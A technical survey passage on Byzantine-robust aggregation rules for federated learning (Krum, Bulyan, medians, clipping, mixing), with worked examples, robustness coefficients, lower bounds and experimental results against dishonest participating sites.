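Krum needs at least 2f + 3 sites so that at least one of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours is honest, even if all f false updates are among them. The server compares every pair of updates, which is 190 pairs for 20 sites, so the computation is of order n²(d + log n).

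The five two-dimensional updates just meet the requirement for f = 1, and each has two neighbours.

| Site | Smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 9 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 and 9 | 11 |
| D | 25 and 29 | 54 |
| E (false) | 656 and 773 | 1,429 |

Krum returns B's update, (2, 3), which lies 1.0 from the honest mean. This is slightly closer than the median and the trimmed mean, but the server discards the other three honest sites' updates.

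Papers define Krum slightly differently. *Fixing by Mixing* counts the n − f nearest updates including the update itself, so it uses n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* makes the same change, which lowers the number of sites needed to 2f + 1. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) also counts n − f updates but sums distances instead of squared distances.

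These details can change the result. With three neighbours and squared distances, B and C tie at 36, and the server has to break the tie arbitrarily. With plain distances instead, B is selected because its score is lower, 9.0 against 9.4. A guarantee proved for one version doesn't automatically hold for another.

### Multi-Krum: averaging several low scorers

Krum keeps only one update, which is wasteful when most sites are honest. Blanchard and colleagues suggest running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the first q selected. This requires n − q > 2f + 2, so with 20 sites and f = 4 the server can average at most nine updates.

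Multi-Krum, now the usual version, calculates the scores once and averages the q updates with the lowest scores. In the five-site example, the four honest sites have the lowest scores, so with q = 4 the server recovers the honest mean exactly. It would not recover that mean if a false update had a lower score than an honest one.

In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their guarantee covers Multi-Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved a bound for it in 2022, limiting the error by the largest distance between two honest updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the variance of the honest updates instead, which a single unusual site affects less. They present their bound as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, a claim that needs qualifying given the 2022 result.

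### Why Krum's first guarantee does not promise a good model

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee concerns the direction of each step. Let g be the true gradient and s the typical distance between g and an honest site's noisy gradient. They prove that, on average, Krum's output has a component of at least

‖g‖ − ηs

in the direction of g, where ‖g‖ is the length of g and

η = √( 2( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

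If this component is positive, the model moves downhill on average.

The difficult case in the proof is when the rule selects a false update. Its score is then no higher than that of any honest update, so it cannot lie far from its honest neighbours. The honest updates' scores may include distances to false neighbours, but each of these scores omits f + 1 other updates. At least one omitted update is honest, and it lies at least as far away as any of the false neighbours. The proof can therefore replace every distance to a false update in these scores with a distance between honest updates.

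With n = 20 and f = 4, η is about 9.5, so the guarantee applies only while the true gradient is more than about 9.5 times as long as the typical noise. This may be true early in training, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves and the noise usually does not. When ‖g‖ falls below ηs, attackers can use the noise to steer the model with false updates.

Larger batches reduce noise slowly, since a site needs 100 times as many examples per batch to cut its noise to a tenth. Adding sites while the Byzantine share stays the same makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. With 200 sites and f = 40, η rises to about 69, so the gradient must be much larger relative to the noise.

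Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero, but they assume that the noise is small relative to the gradient everywhere. Taken literally, this assumption requires the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. They therefore interpret the result to mean only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is at most ηs.

A small gradient doesn't imply a small loss. A neural network's loss has many flat places, including saddle points and poor local minima, and the theorem does not distinguish them from good solutions. An attacker could lead the model to a flat place where it classifies badly without contradicting the theorem.

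### Bulyan and the error hidden in one entry

A distance adds up the differences in all entries, so a false update can hide a large error in one of them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The error that can be hidden grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of model parameters.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest values for each parameter vary around their mean with a standard deviation of σ. Two honest updates are then about 1,414σ apart. A dishonest site that knows the honest mean can submit it with one entry shifted by 900σ. This update is only about 1,345σ from each honest update, closer than the honest updates are to one another. Krum is therefore likely to select it, which moves one parameter by hundreds of times the normal variation.

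Bulyan, the rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, combines distances with a check on every entry. The server

1. runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winner to a list, until the list holds n − 2f updates;
2. finds the median of the listed values for each entry;
3. averages the n − 4f listed values closest to that median.

In the example, the false value lies 900σ from the other values in its entry, so the server excludes that value even if the false update is on the list. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an attacker can then move an entry only by about as much as honest values normally vary in it.

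Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 sites. With exactly that number, the list has 2f + 3 updates, of which at most f are false, and the server averages three values per entry. With twenty sites, Bulyan can tolerate f = 4, Krum f = 8 and the median f = 9. With seven hospitals, Bulyan can tolerate only one dishonest member. Like Krum, it takes on the order of n²d operations.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean already limit the error in each entry, and they need about half as many sites as Bulyan. Bulyan adds an earlier step that compares whole updates, which can remove a site whose values are individually unremarkable but whose update as a whole lies far from the rest.

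### The geometric median

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to all the updates, so every update pulls on it equally hard, whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances and is pulled harder by updates that are farther away. A minority of false updates cannot outweigh an honest majority that pulls the geometric median the other way, so the rule needs only 2f + 1 sites to tolerate f false ones.

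No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it. It starts from a guess and averages the updates, weighting each by one divided by its distance from the guess. It then repeats this from the new point. For the five example updates, this converges near (2.0, 3.4), which is 1.1 from the honest mean. *Fixing by Mixing* lists a method that takes on the order of dn + d/ε² operations to reach accuracy ε.

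Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, divide the sites into groups, average the gradients within each group and take the geometric median of the group averages. Averaging reduces the noise in honest groups, but one false gradient can corrupt its group's average. With 20 sites in five groups of four, three dishonest sites in different groups can control three of the five averages, a majority.

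According to Yin and colleagues' summary, Chen, Su and Xu prove an error of order √δ/√m + 1/√(nm) for strongly convex losses and sites with the same distribution. Yin and colleagues' own rate has δ in place of √δ. If 4% of the sites are Byzantine, that factor is 0.04 in their rate and 0.2 in Chen, Su and Xu's.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2022) adapts the geometric median to federated averaging. Its algorithm computes the median iteratively. Each iteration needs only a weighted mean, so the server can run it under secure aggregation, which reveals only sums. The paper's convergence proof covers least-squares problems with additive models, which are much simpler than deep networks.

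### Centred clipping

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proposes a rule that neither sorts nor selects updates. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the combined update from the previous round. It limits each update's distance from v to a radius τ and averages the results:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

An update xᵢ within the radius τ keeps its full effect. A more distant one keeps its direction but counts as if it were at distance τ. One false update, however extreme, can therefore move the result by at most τ/n in each pass.

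If v is (0, 0) and τ is 5 in the five-site example, the server shortens E's update from a length of 28.3 to 5 and D's honest update from 7.1 to 5. The new v is (1.28, 3.05), which is 1.7 from the honest mean. A better starting point would give a better result, and the server can make further passes.

Each pass takes on the order of dn operations. The server does not need to specify f, but it does need a τ suited to how widely honest updates spread. If τ is too large, false updates have more influence, and if it is too small, honest updates lose much of their effect. The guarantee covers a Byzantine share of up to about 10%, whereas the median needs only an honest majority. The paper combines the rule with momentum, so sites send running averages of their gradients.

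### One measure for different rules

The original guarantees are hard to compare. Yin and colleagues bound the error of the final parameters, Blanchard and colleagues the average direction of a step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues the error in one entry. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a common measure, (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f sites,

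‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², the sum running over the sites in S.

Here x̄_S is the mean of the updates from S. If S is the set of honest sites, the left side is the squared distance between the server's result and the honest mean. The sum on the right, divided by n − f, is the variance of the honest updates, which measures how far they typically lie from their mean. The squared distance is at most κ (kappa) times this variance.

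In the five-site example, the squared distances of the honest updates from (3, 3) are 10, 1, 1 and 20, so their variance is 8. Krum's result has a squared error of 1, or 0.13 times the variance. The same ratio is 0.14 for the geometric median, 0.25 for the coordinate-wise median, 0.28 for the trimmed mean and 4.1 for the plain mean.

The inequality must hold for every set S because the server doesn't know which sites are honest. Suppose D were the false site instead of E. The honest mean would then be (−3.75, 7.75) and the variance about 139. Krum's result would have a squared error of 55.6, or 0.40 times the variance. A valid κ must cover all such cases for all possible updates. No finite κ works for the plain mean because a single false update can move it anywhere.

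The coefficient κ also appears in a bound on training. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that, with full gradients, the squared length of the final gradient is at most 4κ times a bound on the variance of honest gradients, plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds.

### How the proofs obtain κ

For the trimmed mean, each false value that survives trimming in a given entry can be paired with two dropped honest values, one above it and one below, without using any honest value twice. Because the false value lies between its partners, at least one of them is at least as far from the honest mean. The surviving false values therefore contribute no more squared error than the dropped honest values, and the honest variance bounds that error.

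Squared errors in different entries add up, so a bound for single numbers also holds for vectors with the same κ. For the coordinate-wise rules, the bound holds in each entry separately. For Krum, (f, κ)-robustness limits only the total error, and an error that is small relative to the total variance of a million entries can still be huge for one of them. Bulyan was designed to close this gap.

The proof for Krum uses the version with n − f neighbours, including the update itself. The average squared distance between honest updates is twice their variance, so the winner's average squared distance to its neighbours is at most that. At least n − 2f of those neighbours are honest. The winner's distance from the honest mean is at most its distance to any one of these honest neighbours plus that neighbour's distance to the mean, which gives κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues weight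 the two distances more carefully and reduce the 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83.

### What the published constants can and cannot compare

*Fixing by Mixing* proves the constants in the following table, and Chen and colleagues list them side by side.

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
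| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.7 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.0 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 |

These limits depend only on the share f/n, so they also apply to the example with five sites and f = 1. When E was the false site in that example, the ratios were between 0.13 and 0.28, far below the limits.

The lower bound comes from a case in which 16 sites report 0 and four report 1. If the 16 are honest, their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest sites could also be the four that reported 1 and 12 of the others. The honest reports then have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, one third of the variance.

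The other constants are upper bounds on a rule's worst case. A looser proof gives a larger constant for the same rule, so a smaller constant doesn't establish that a rule is better. Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ valid for a rule and give lower and upper bounds for it. With 20 sites and f = 4, κ* lies between 1.29 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.33 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when the server averages 16 updates.

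Krum's lower limit comes from a case in which honest sites disagree. Nine report 1, seven report 0, and the four false sites also report 0. Eleven of the 20 reports are 0, and Krum returns 0, although the honest mean is 0.56. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median also return 0, so the same lower limit of 1.29 applies to them.

Suppose a server using Multi-Krum receives reports of 0 from 12 honest sites, −1 from four honest sites and just under 1 from four false sites. The false reports score slightly lower than the −1s because they are slightly closer to the zeros. The server therefore averages the zeros with the false reports and gets about 0.25, whereas the honest mean is −0.25.

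At this share of Byzantine sites, the ranges overlap. The trimmed mean's κ* lies between 0.33 and 2.7, so it could be smaller or larger than Krum's. With 100 sites and f = 1, the trimmed mean's κ* is at most 0.062, while that of Krum and both medians is at least 0.98. The trimmed mean still averages 98 values for each entry, whereas the other three rules can return a value that only about half the honest sites support.

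The bounds for Multi-Krum are especially loose when few sites are Byzantine. For f = 0 and q = n, Bareilles and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 1, although Multi-Krum then simply averages the honest updates and has zero error.

Even exact coefficients would rank the rules only by their worst cases, and an attacker may not find the worst case for every rule. *Fixing by Mixing* tested the rules on handwritten digits with 17 sites, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal data. The formulas give the trimmed mean a coefficient of 3.9 and the geometric median 8.3, where lower is better. Yet the lowest accuracy across five attacks was 27.5% with the trimmed mean and 57.9% with the geometric median.

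## Proofs about what no rule can achieve

A rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest reports, and no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). This lower bound applies to a single aggregation step. Related proofs cover whole training runs and apply to every method a server might use if it has no data of its own and cannot tell which sites are honest.

### Why unequal data leave a permanent error

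Suppose 20 sites, four of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter. Sixteen sites report gradients of a loss that is lowest at 0, and the other four report gradients of an equally steep loss that is lowest at z. If those four are the Byzantine sites, the right answer is 0. But the Byzantine sites could instead be four of the sixteen, sending the same reports as the other twelve. The honest sites are then twelve at 0 and four at z, and the right answer is z/4. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its model is at least z/8 from the right answer in one of them. Further rounds don't help, because the reports are still the same in both cases.

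*Fixing by Mixing* turns this argument into a general bound. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients, whatever the current parameters. No method can then guarantee that the squared length of the final honest gradient falls below

¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G².

With 20 sites and f = 4, this is G²/12, so a gradient of length 0.29G can remain however long training runs. If all honest gradients are identical, G and the bound are both zero.

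A single limit G² for all parameters is unrealistic even for linear regression. Suppose one honest site's gradient is θ, the model's only parameter, and another's is always 0. Their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. *Robust Distributed Learning* therefore lets the honest variance grow with the average honest gradient g:

variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

Under this condition, and for strongly convex losses, no method can guarantee any finite error unless

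f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Even below this breakdown point, the final loss may exceed the lowest honest loss by at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. The breakdown point is one half when B² = 0, one third when B² = 1 and one quarter when B² = 2. With 20 sites and f = 4, the fraction in front of G² rises from 0.33 at B² = 0 to 1 at B² = 2. At B² = 3 the error has no limit.

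The proof relies on honest sites whose data carry little information about the question. Suppose four sites have a steep loss lowest at z, four have an equally steep loss lowest at 0, and the remaining twelve have an almost flat loss lowest at 0. One of the two steep groups is Byzantine. The flat sites barely affect the right answer, which is close to z if the first group is honest and 0 if the second is. A rule cannot use the flat sites to tell which group is honest, just as twelve hospitals that rarely see a disease could not settle a dispute between two groups of four hospitals that see it often.

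The maximum distance between the two answers depends on B. If the twelve losses are flat, twelve honest gradients are zero and the other four share some common value, so the variance of all sixteen is three times the square of their mean. A B² of 3 permits this at any distance z, so the error can be as large as the attacker likes. In general, the ratio of the variance to the square of the mean is (n − 2f)/f, which is at most B² exactly when f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²).

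For convex losses, the paper shows that the condition always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest site's loss. The breakdown point is then one fifth if L is twice μ, and one in 21 if L is ten times μ. Gupta and Vaidya's limit for norm filtering also falls as the ratio of curvatures rises, so this weakness is not specific to their filter. This value of B² always suffices, but a particular federation may satisfy the condition with a much smaller one, which would give it a higher breakdown point.

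In the experiment with one digit per honest site, four different rules stopped working once more than a quarter of the sites were Byzantine. *Robust Distributed Learning* offers the theorem as the first formal explanation. A breakdown at one quarter would fit B² = 2, but the experiment used only one attack, and the failure of four rules does not show that every rule would fail. The rules' own guarantees also end before the theoretical limit. With full gradients, a rule with coefficient κ has a guarantee only if κB² is below 1, and the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over many rounds, is then at most

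κG² / (1 − κB²).

With 20 sites and f = 4, the best conceivable κ of 1/3 allows any B² below 3, while the trimmed mean's proven κ of 2.7 allows only values below 0.375. The proven speed of training also drops by the factor 1 − κB², and the paper leaves open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

### Averaging updates before aggregating them

Krum and the median often return a value that suits only the largest group of honest sites, so their errors are larger than the unavoidable minimum. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes a remedy that adds little computation. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s updates, averages each bucket and gives the averages to an ordinary robust rule. Averages of random pairs of honest updates have about half the variance of the individual updates,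 so the rule is less likely to mistake an unusual honest site for a dishonest one.

As in Chen, Su and Xu's grouping, the weakness is that one false update can control its bucket's average. With 20 sites, f = 4 and s = 2, the server gets ten averages, and the attackers control four of them if they land in different buckets, which happens in 69% of random shuffles. This doubles the Byzantine share from 20% to 40%. Buckets of three would give seven averages, and four false ones would be a majority. To keep a worst-case guarantee, s can be at most n/(2f), rounded down.

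Bucketing also reduces the variance among honest updates only on average over shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that a shuffle may put identical updates in the same bucket, which leaves the variance unchanged even if every site is honest. Training has many rounds, and attackers can do the most damage in those where the shuffle reduces the variance least.

The paper's own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. Any two groups of n − f updates share at least n − 2f members, so the averages are more alike than the original updates were.

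In the earlier case, nine honest sites report 1, seven honest sites report 0 and four false sites also report 0. Krum returns 0, although the honest mean is 0.56. With mixing, each 1 becomes the average of nine 1s and seven 0s, which is 0.56. Each 0 becomes the average of eleven 0s and five 1s, which is 0.31. Krum then returns 0.31, and its error falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

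8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For rules such as Krum and the two medians, whose κ stays near or above a constant even when very few sites are Byzantine, mixing makes the guarantee proportional to f/n, as the lower bound requires. However, the constant of proportionality is large. With 100 sites and f = 2, mixing lowers Krum's proven coefficient from 6.1 to 1.2, but with 20 sites and f = 4 it raises it from 8 to 18. Krum's proven coefficient improves only when fewer than about a tenth of the sites are Byzantine.

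Experiments suggest that mixing helps well beyond that range. *Fixing by Mixing* also tested both methods in its digit experiment with 17 sites, four of them Byzantine. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across the five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
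| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. Bucketing made the geometric median worse. With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean gave identical results, because pairing 17 updates leaves nine averages, and trimming four from each end leaves only the middle one. Mixing improved the trimmed mean by 52 points, although its guarantee was already of the best possible order without mixing. A worst-case coefficient evidently misses much of what happens in training. The figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, since they record the best accuracy at any of 800 steps. The results with bucketing also varied a lot between the five runs.

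Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, which takes on the order of dn² operations, and to assume a value for f. Neither method removes the permanent error, because both start from reports that fit more than one set of honest sites.

### When a site does better with less collaboration

A site with plenty of data may lose more from this error than it gains from the other sites' data. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, work out the balance for sites that each want to estimate the mean of their own distribution. A site gives weight λ to the robust aggregate and 1 − λ to its own estimate. When there are many sites, the weight that minimises the upper bound on its error is close to

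λ = v / ((κ + 1)v + D² + κΔ²).

Here v is the sampling variance of the site's own estimate, D is the distance between the site's true mean and the honest sites' average, and Δ² is the variance of the honest sites' true means.

In their simulations, 600 sites hold 20 examples each, with v = 11.25 and a typical D² and Δ² of 4. If 100 sites are Byzantine and the rule has the best possible κ of 0.25, λ is 0.59. Without attackers, κ could be zero and λ would be 0.74. With the same 100 Byzantine sites but 200 examples per site, v falls to 1.125 and λ to 0.18, so each site should rely mostly on its own data.

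Even with 150 Byzantine sites, collaborating with the best choice of λ halved the error that sites had on their own. The formula minimises a bound rather than the error itself, but the best λ in the simulations followed the predicted trends. For binary classification, Allouah and colleagues conclude that sites with simple enough tasks often do better on their own when some of the others are Byzantine.

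### Guessing the number of Byzantine sites

So far the server has known f. Chen and colleagues analyse what happens when it guesses wrong. Let a be the assumed f.

If a is too low, the error can be unlimited. Suppose 20 sites take part and the server trims two values from each end, but three sites each send a million. One of these values survives the trimming and adds 62,500 to the mean of the remaining 16. Chen and colleagues prove that for any a, some rule has a valid guarantee against a Byzantine sites but no guarantee against more. The coordinate-wise median has no setting for a and tolerates any minority, so not every rule fails as soon as f exceeds a.

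If a is too high, the server pays in accuracy. A rule that guarantees protection against a Byzantine sites must have a coefficient of at least

a/(n − f − a)

when only f are present. With 20 sites and f = 2, this is 0.125 if the server assumes 2 and 0.8 if it assumes 8.

A small example explains the second figure. Twelve sites report 0 and eight report 1. A server that assumes eight Byzantine sites must allow for all the 1s being false. The honest reports would then be identical, so the rule must return exactly 0. But if only two sites are Byzantine and both reported 0, the honest reports are ten 0s and eight 1s, with a mean of 0.44 and a variance of 0.247. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 0.198, which is 0.8 times the variance.

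This penalty also applies to rules without a setting for a. The coordinate-wise median protects against nine Byzantine sites out of 20, so the formula applies with a = 9, and the median's coefficient with two attackers is at least 1.

Chen and colleagues also show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing has a coefficient of at most 84 times the lower bound. This establishes how the best achievable error grows with a, but a factor of 84 is too wide to predict a real system's accuracy. Their bounds on the trained model when sites take several local steps per round depend on the same fraction. They recommend never underestimating the number of malicious sites and overestimating it by as little as possible. The server can do this only if it has information about f from outside the reports, such as from contracts or audits.

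### What protection costs when nobody attacks

With no Byzantine sites at all, the lowest possible coefficient is

a/(n − a),

a result that Chen and colleagues credit in a table to work by Yang and co-authors from 2025. (A remark in their text gives the denominator as n − 2a, which does not fit their general formula at f = 0.) The trimmed mean achieves this value exactly.

The following table gives the lower bound for 20 sites.

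| Assumed f | No Byzantine sites | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

Most of the error comes from guarding against possible attackers. If a server is set to tolerate eight Byzantine sites, the coefficient is 0.67 even when there are none, and two actual attackers raise it only to 0.80. If all 20 sites in the previous example are honest, the rule still returns 0, although their mean is 0.4.

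The loss depends on how much honest sites differ, because the coefficient multiplies their variance. It may be negligible for phones with similar users. Small federations can't keep the coefficient low if they assume any Byzantine sites. With five hospitals, it is 0.25 for one assumed Byzantine site and 0.67 for two. The loss also falls more heavily on honest sites that differ from the majority, because a robust rule departs from the honest mean by discounting them.

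### Rounds with an unlucky sample

Guarantees apply to the sites that report in a given round. When only some take part, their Byzantine share can be much higher than the population's. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If k of N sites take part at random and f of the N are Byzantine, the probability that the sample contains exactly i Byzantine sites is

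C(f, i) · C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose 20 of 100 sites are Byzantine and the server draws ten per round. At least half of the ten are Byzantine in about 2.5% of rounds. If the draws are independent between rounds, the probability that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Larger samples reduce the risk quickly. With 20 sites per round, at least half are Byzantine in 0.065% of rounds, and the probability over 100 rounds is about 6%.

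If a server sets its assumed f to match the share of Byzantine sites in the population, its samples will exceed f far more often. When that share is one fifth and the server samples ten sites, f is two, but almost a third of samples contain more than two Byzantine sites.

| Assumed f among ten sites | Rounds with more Byzantine sites than assumed | Lowest κ with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.25 |
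| 3 | 11% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.67 |

The server can cover more of the unlucky rounds only by giving up accuracy in all the others.

These figures assume that Byzantine and honest sites are equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas note that if sites decide when to report, attackers may time their reports to their advantage. If the 20 Byzantine sites take part in every round and each of the 80 honest sites takes part in a tenth of rounds, an average round has 20 Byzantine sites and eight honest ones.

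### A broken condition and a broken model

A round that violates a rule's condition has no guarantee, but it need not ruin the model. The attackers may send something ineffective, and later rounds can repair the damage. Maric and Abbas make this distinction and run a simulation with 200 sites, 15% of which are Byzantine and reverse the signs of their updates. The server combines the updates using the coordinate-wise median. When 30% of the sites take part in each round, the squared error of the parameters falls below 0.001. When 3% take part, the model still learns, but the error settles near 0.01 and keeps fluctuating.

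The simulation doesn't show how much of the difference is due to attackers, because six reports per round are noisier than 60 even if all are honest. The simulation also counts a round as exposed once a third of its sites are Byzantine, although the median tolerates any Byzantine share below half.

They then have the server skip rounds with fewer than eight sites. The error falls smoothly, but more slowly, because the server discards many rounds. Saving updates until eight have arrived restores most of the speed. A minimum number of sites doesn't guarantee an honest majority, though. When exactly eight of these 200 sites take part, half or more are Byzantine in about 2% of rounds.

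Training can fail when very few sites take part. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) trained a small ten-class image classifier on 20 sites with unequal data. In their most extreme setting, 30% of the sites were Byzantine and only two sites took part in each round. The attackers sent updates pointing against the honest direction. With the coordinate-wise median, accuracy was 10.00% in all 20 rounds, and the model gave every test image the same label.

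Attackers caused only part of the median's failure. Two reports have no middle value, and this implementation returned the smaller of the two for each parameter. If one report is the reverse of the other, the smaller value is negative whichever site sent it, so the server lowers every parameter. Two different honest reports also produce a downward bias. Random draws from these 20 sites would give two honest reports in 48% of rounds, yet the median did not recover during these attack-free rounds. In shorter runs with no Byzantine sites and two sites per round, the median reached 41.2%, while the plain mean reached 53.0%.

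Krum failed in another way. It needs at least 2f + 3 sites, so two are too few even for f = 0. The version in the experiment did not check this requirement before running. In round seven it selected a corrupted update, and 545,066 of the model's 545,098 parameters stopped being valid numbers. A version that checked first did not run with two sites, which is safer.

Meeting the condition did not guarantee success either. Krum met it in runs with ten sites per round and an assumed f of 2, but its accuracy was 51.15% under one attack and 10.00% under another. These results don't contradict Krum's theorem, which requires honest updates to come from a single distribution and the gradient to be large compared with the noise. The assumed f was also sometimes too low. With four Byzantine sites among 20, a random draw of ten contains three or more of them in 29% of rounds.

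Bulyan seemed to have a sharp threshold. With 11 sites and an assumed f of 2, it exactly met its requirement of 4f + 3 sites and reached about 52% accuracy under both attacks. When the Byzantine share rose from 20% to 30%, the assumed f became 3, the requirement rose to 15 sites and accuracy fell to 10.00%. The drop could be due to the unmet requirement, the additional attackers or both, since the two changed together.

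The server can avoid unlucky samples by storing each site's latest report and aggregating all of them in every round. The share of Byzantine reports then matches the share of Byzantine sites in the population, but most reports are out of date. Saranraj and colleagues combined this method with their own trimming rule. With two of 20 sites reporting per round and no attackers, the combination reached only 22.6% after ten rounds. All their runs with this method on the same images improved with more rounds.

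### Where an acceptable result may lie

The limits above apply to the result's distance from the honest mean. Researchers in distributed computing often use a validity condition instead, which requires the result to lie in a region around the honest reports. For single numbers, the usual region is the range from the smallest to the largest honest report.

The natural extension to vectors is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the honest updates. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, recall that this is possible only if

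f < n/(d + 1),

where d is the number of parameters. The reason is that any n − f updates could be the honest ones, so the result must lie in the hull of every such group. Suppose three sites, one of them Byzantine, send updates that form a triangle. Each pair could be the honest one, and the hull of a pair is the edge between its two updates. The three edges have no point in common. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one Byzantine site would take more than a million sites.

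Cambus and colleagues therefore propose that the output should lie in the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. If the triangle in the example has equal sides, its centre lies in the ball of every pair, so it meets this condition. But they prove that this condition also can't be guaranteed if n ≤ (d + 1)f − d and f is at least d − 1. With five parameters and four Byzantine sites, 19 sites are too few, although nine would be enough for an honest majority. Adding parameters doesn't help, because all the updates could be zero in the new entries.

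An honest majority is enough if the result may lie slightly outside the ball. Cambus and colleagues give a rule whose result is always within c times the ball's radius of the ball's centre, where c is below √2 (about 1.41). No rule can guarantee a smaller factor for models with two parameters. The geometric median also stays within a constant multiple of the radius, and that multiple is smaller when fewer sites are Byzantine.

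The honest mean lies inside the ball, so a result that meets the relaxed condition is at most c + 1 radii from that mean. One unusual honest site can make this limit very loose. Suppose 15 honest sites report 0, one honest site reports 100 and four sites are Byzantine. The ball has a radius of 50, so with c = √2 the result may be up to 121 from the honest mean of 6.25. The trimmed mean's proven κ limits its error in the same case to about 40, because that limit depends on the variance, which a single distant site affects less than it affects the radius.

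## Experiments with false updates designed to look honest

The proofs apply only under conditions that real training often doesn't meet, so researchers also test the rules by attacking them in experiments. Since 2019, many of these experiments have used false updates that fall among the honest ones, because most robust rules already remove false updates that stand out.

### How a typical experiment works

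Researchers usually simulate the sites. They divide a public image dataset among them, often MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs for training), and make some sites Byzantine. They then train the same network once for each combination of rule and attack and compare its accuracy on test images. Both datasets have ten classes, so an accuracy near 10% is no better than guessing.

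If the images are divided at random, the sites hold similar data. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the sites differ by distributing only part of the images at random. They sort the rest by label and hand them out in order, so each site gets extra images of one or two classes.

Most studies assume a well-informed attacker. In *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the Byzantine sites see every honest gradient. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022), they can also estimate the server's previous combined update, but do not know which rule the server uses. But the attackers in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) see only the data of the sites they control, which is enough to estimate the honest average when all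 sites hold similar data.

Experiments often help the server too. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared their method with older rules that were given the true share of Byzantine sites, a setup they call somewhat unrealistic.

### Why crude false updates rarely get through

Xu and colleagues tested crude and subtle attacks in the same setting. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 across 50 sites, ten of them Byzantine, with similar data at every site. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that each rule reached during training. The last three attacks and SignGuard, their own method, are explained below.

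| Rule | No attack | Added noise | Reversed signs | Small shifts | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.16 | 46.34 | 79.63 | 55.86 | 23.84 | 18.17 |
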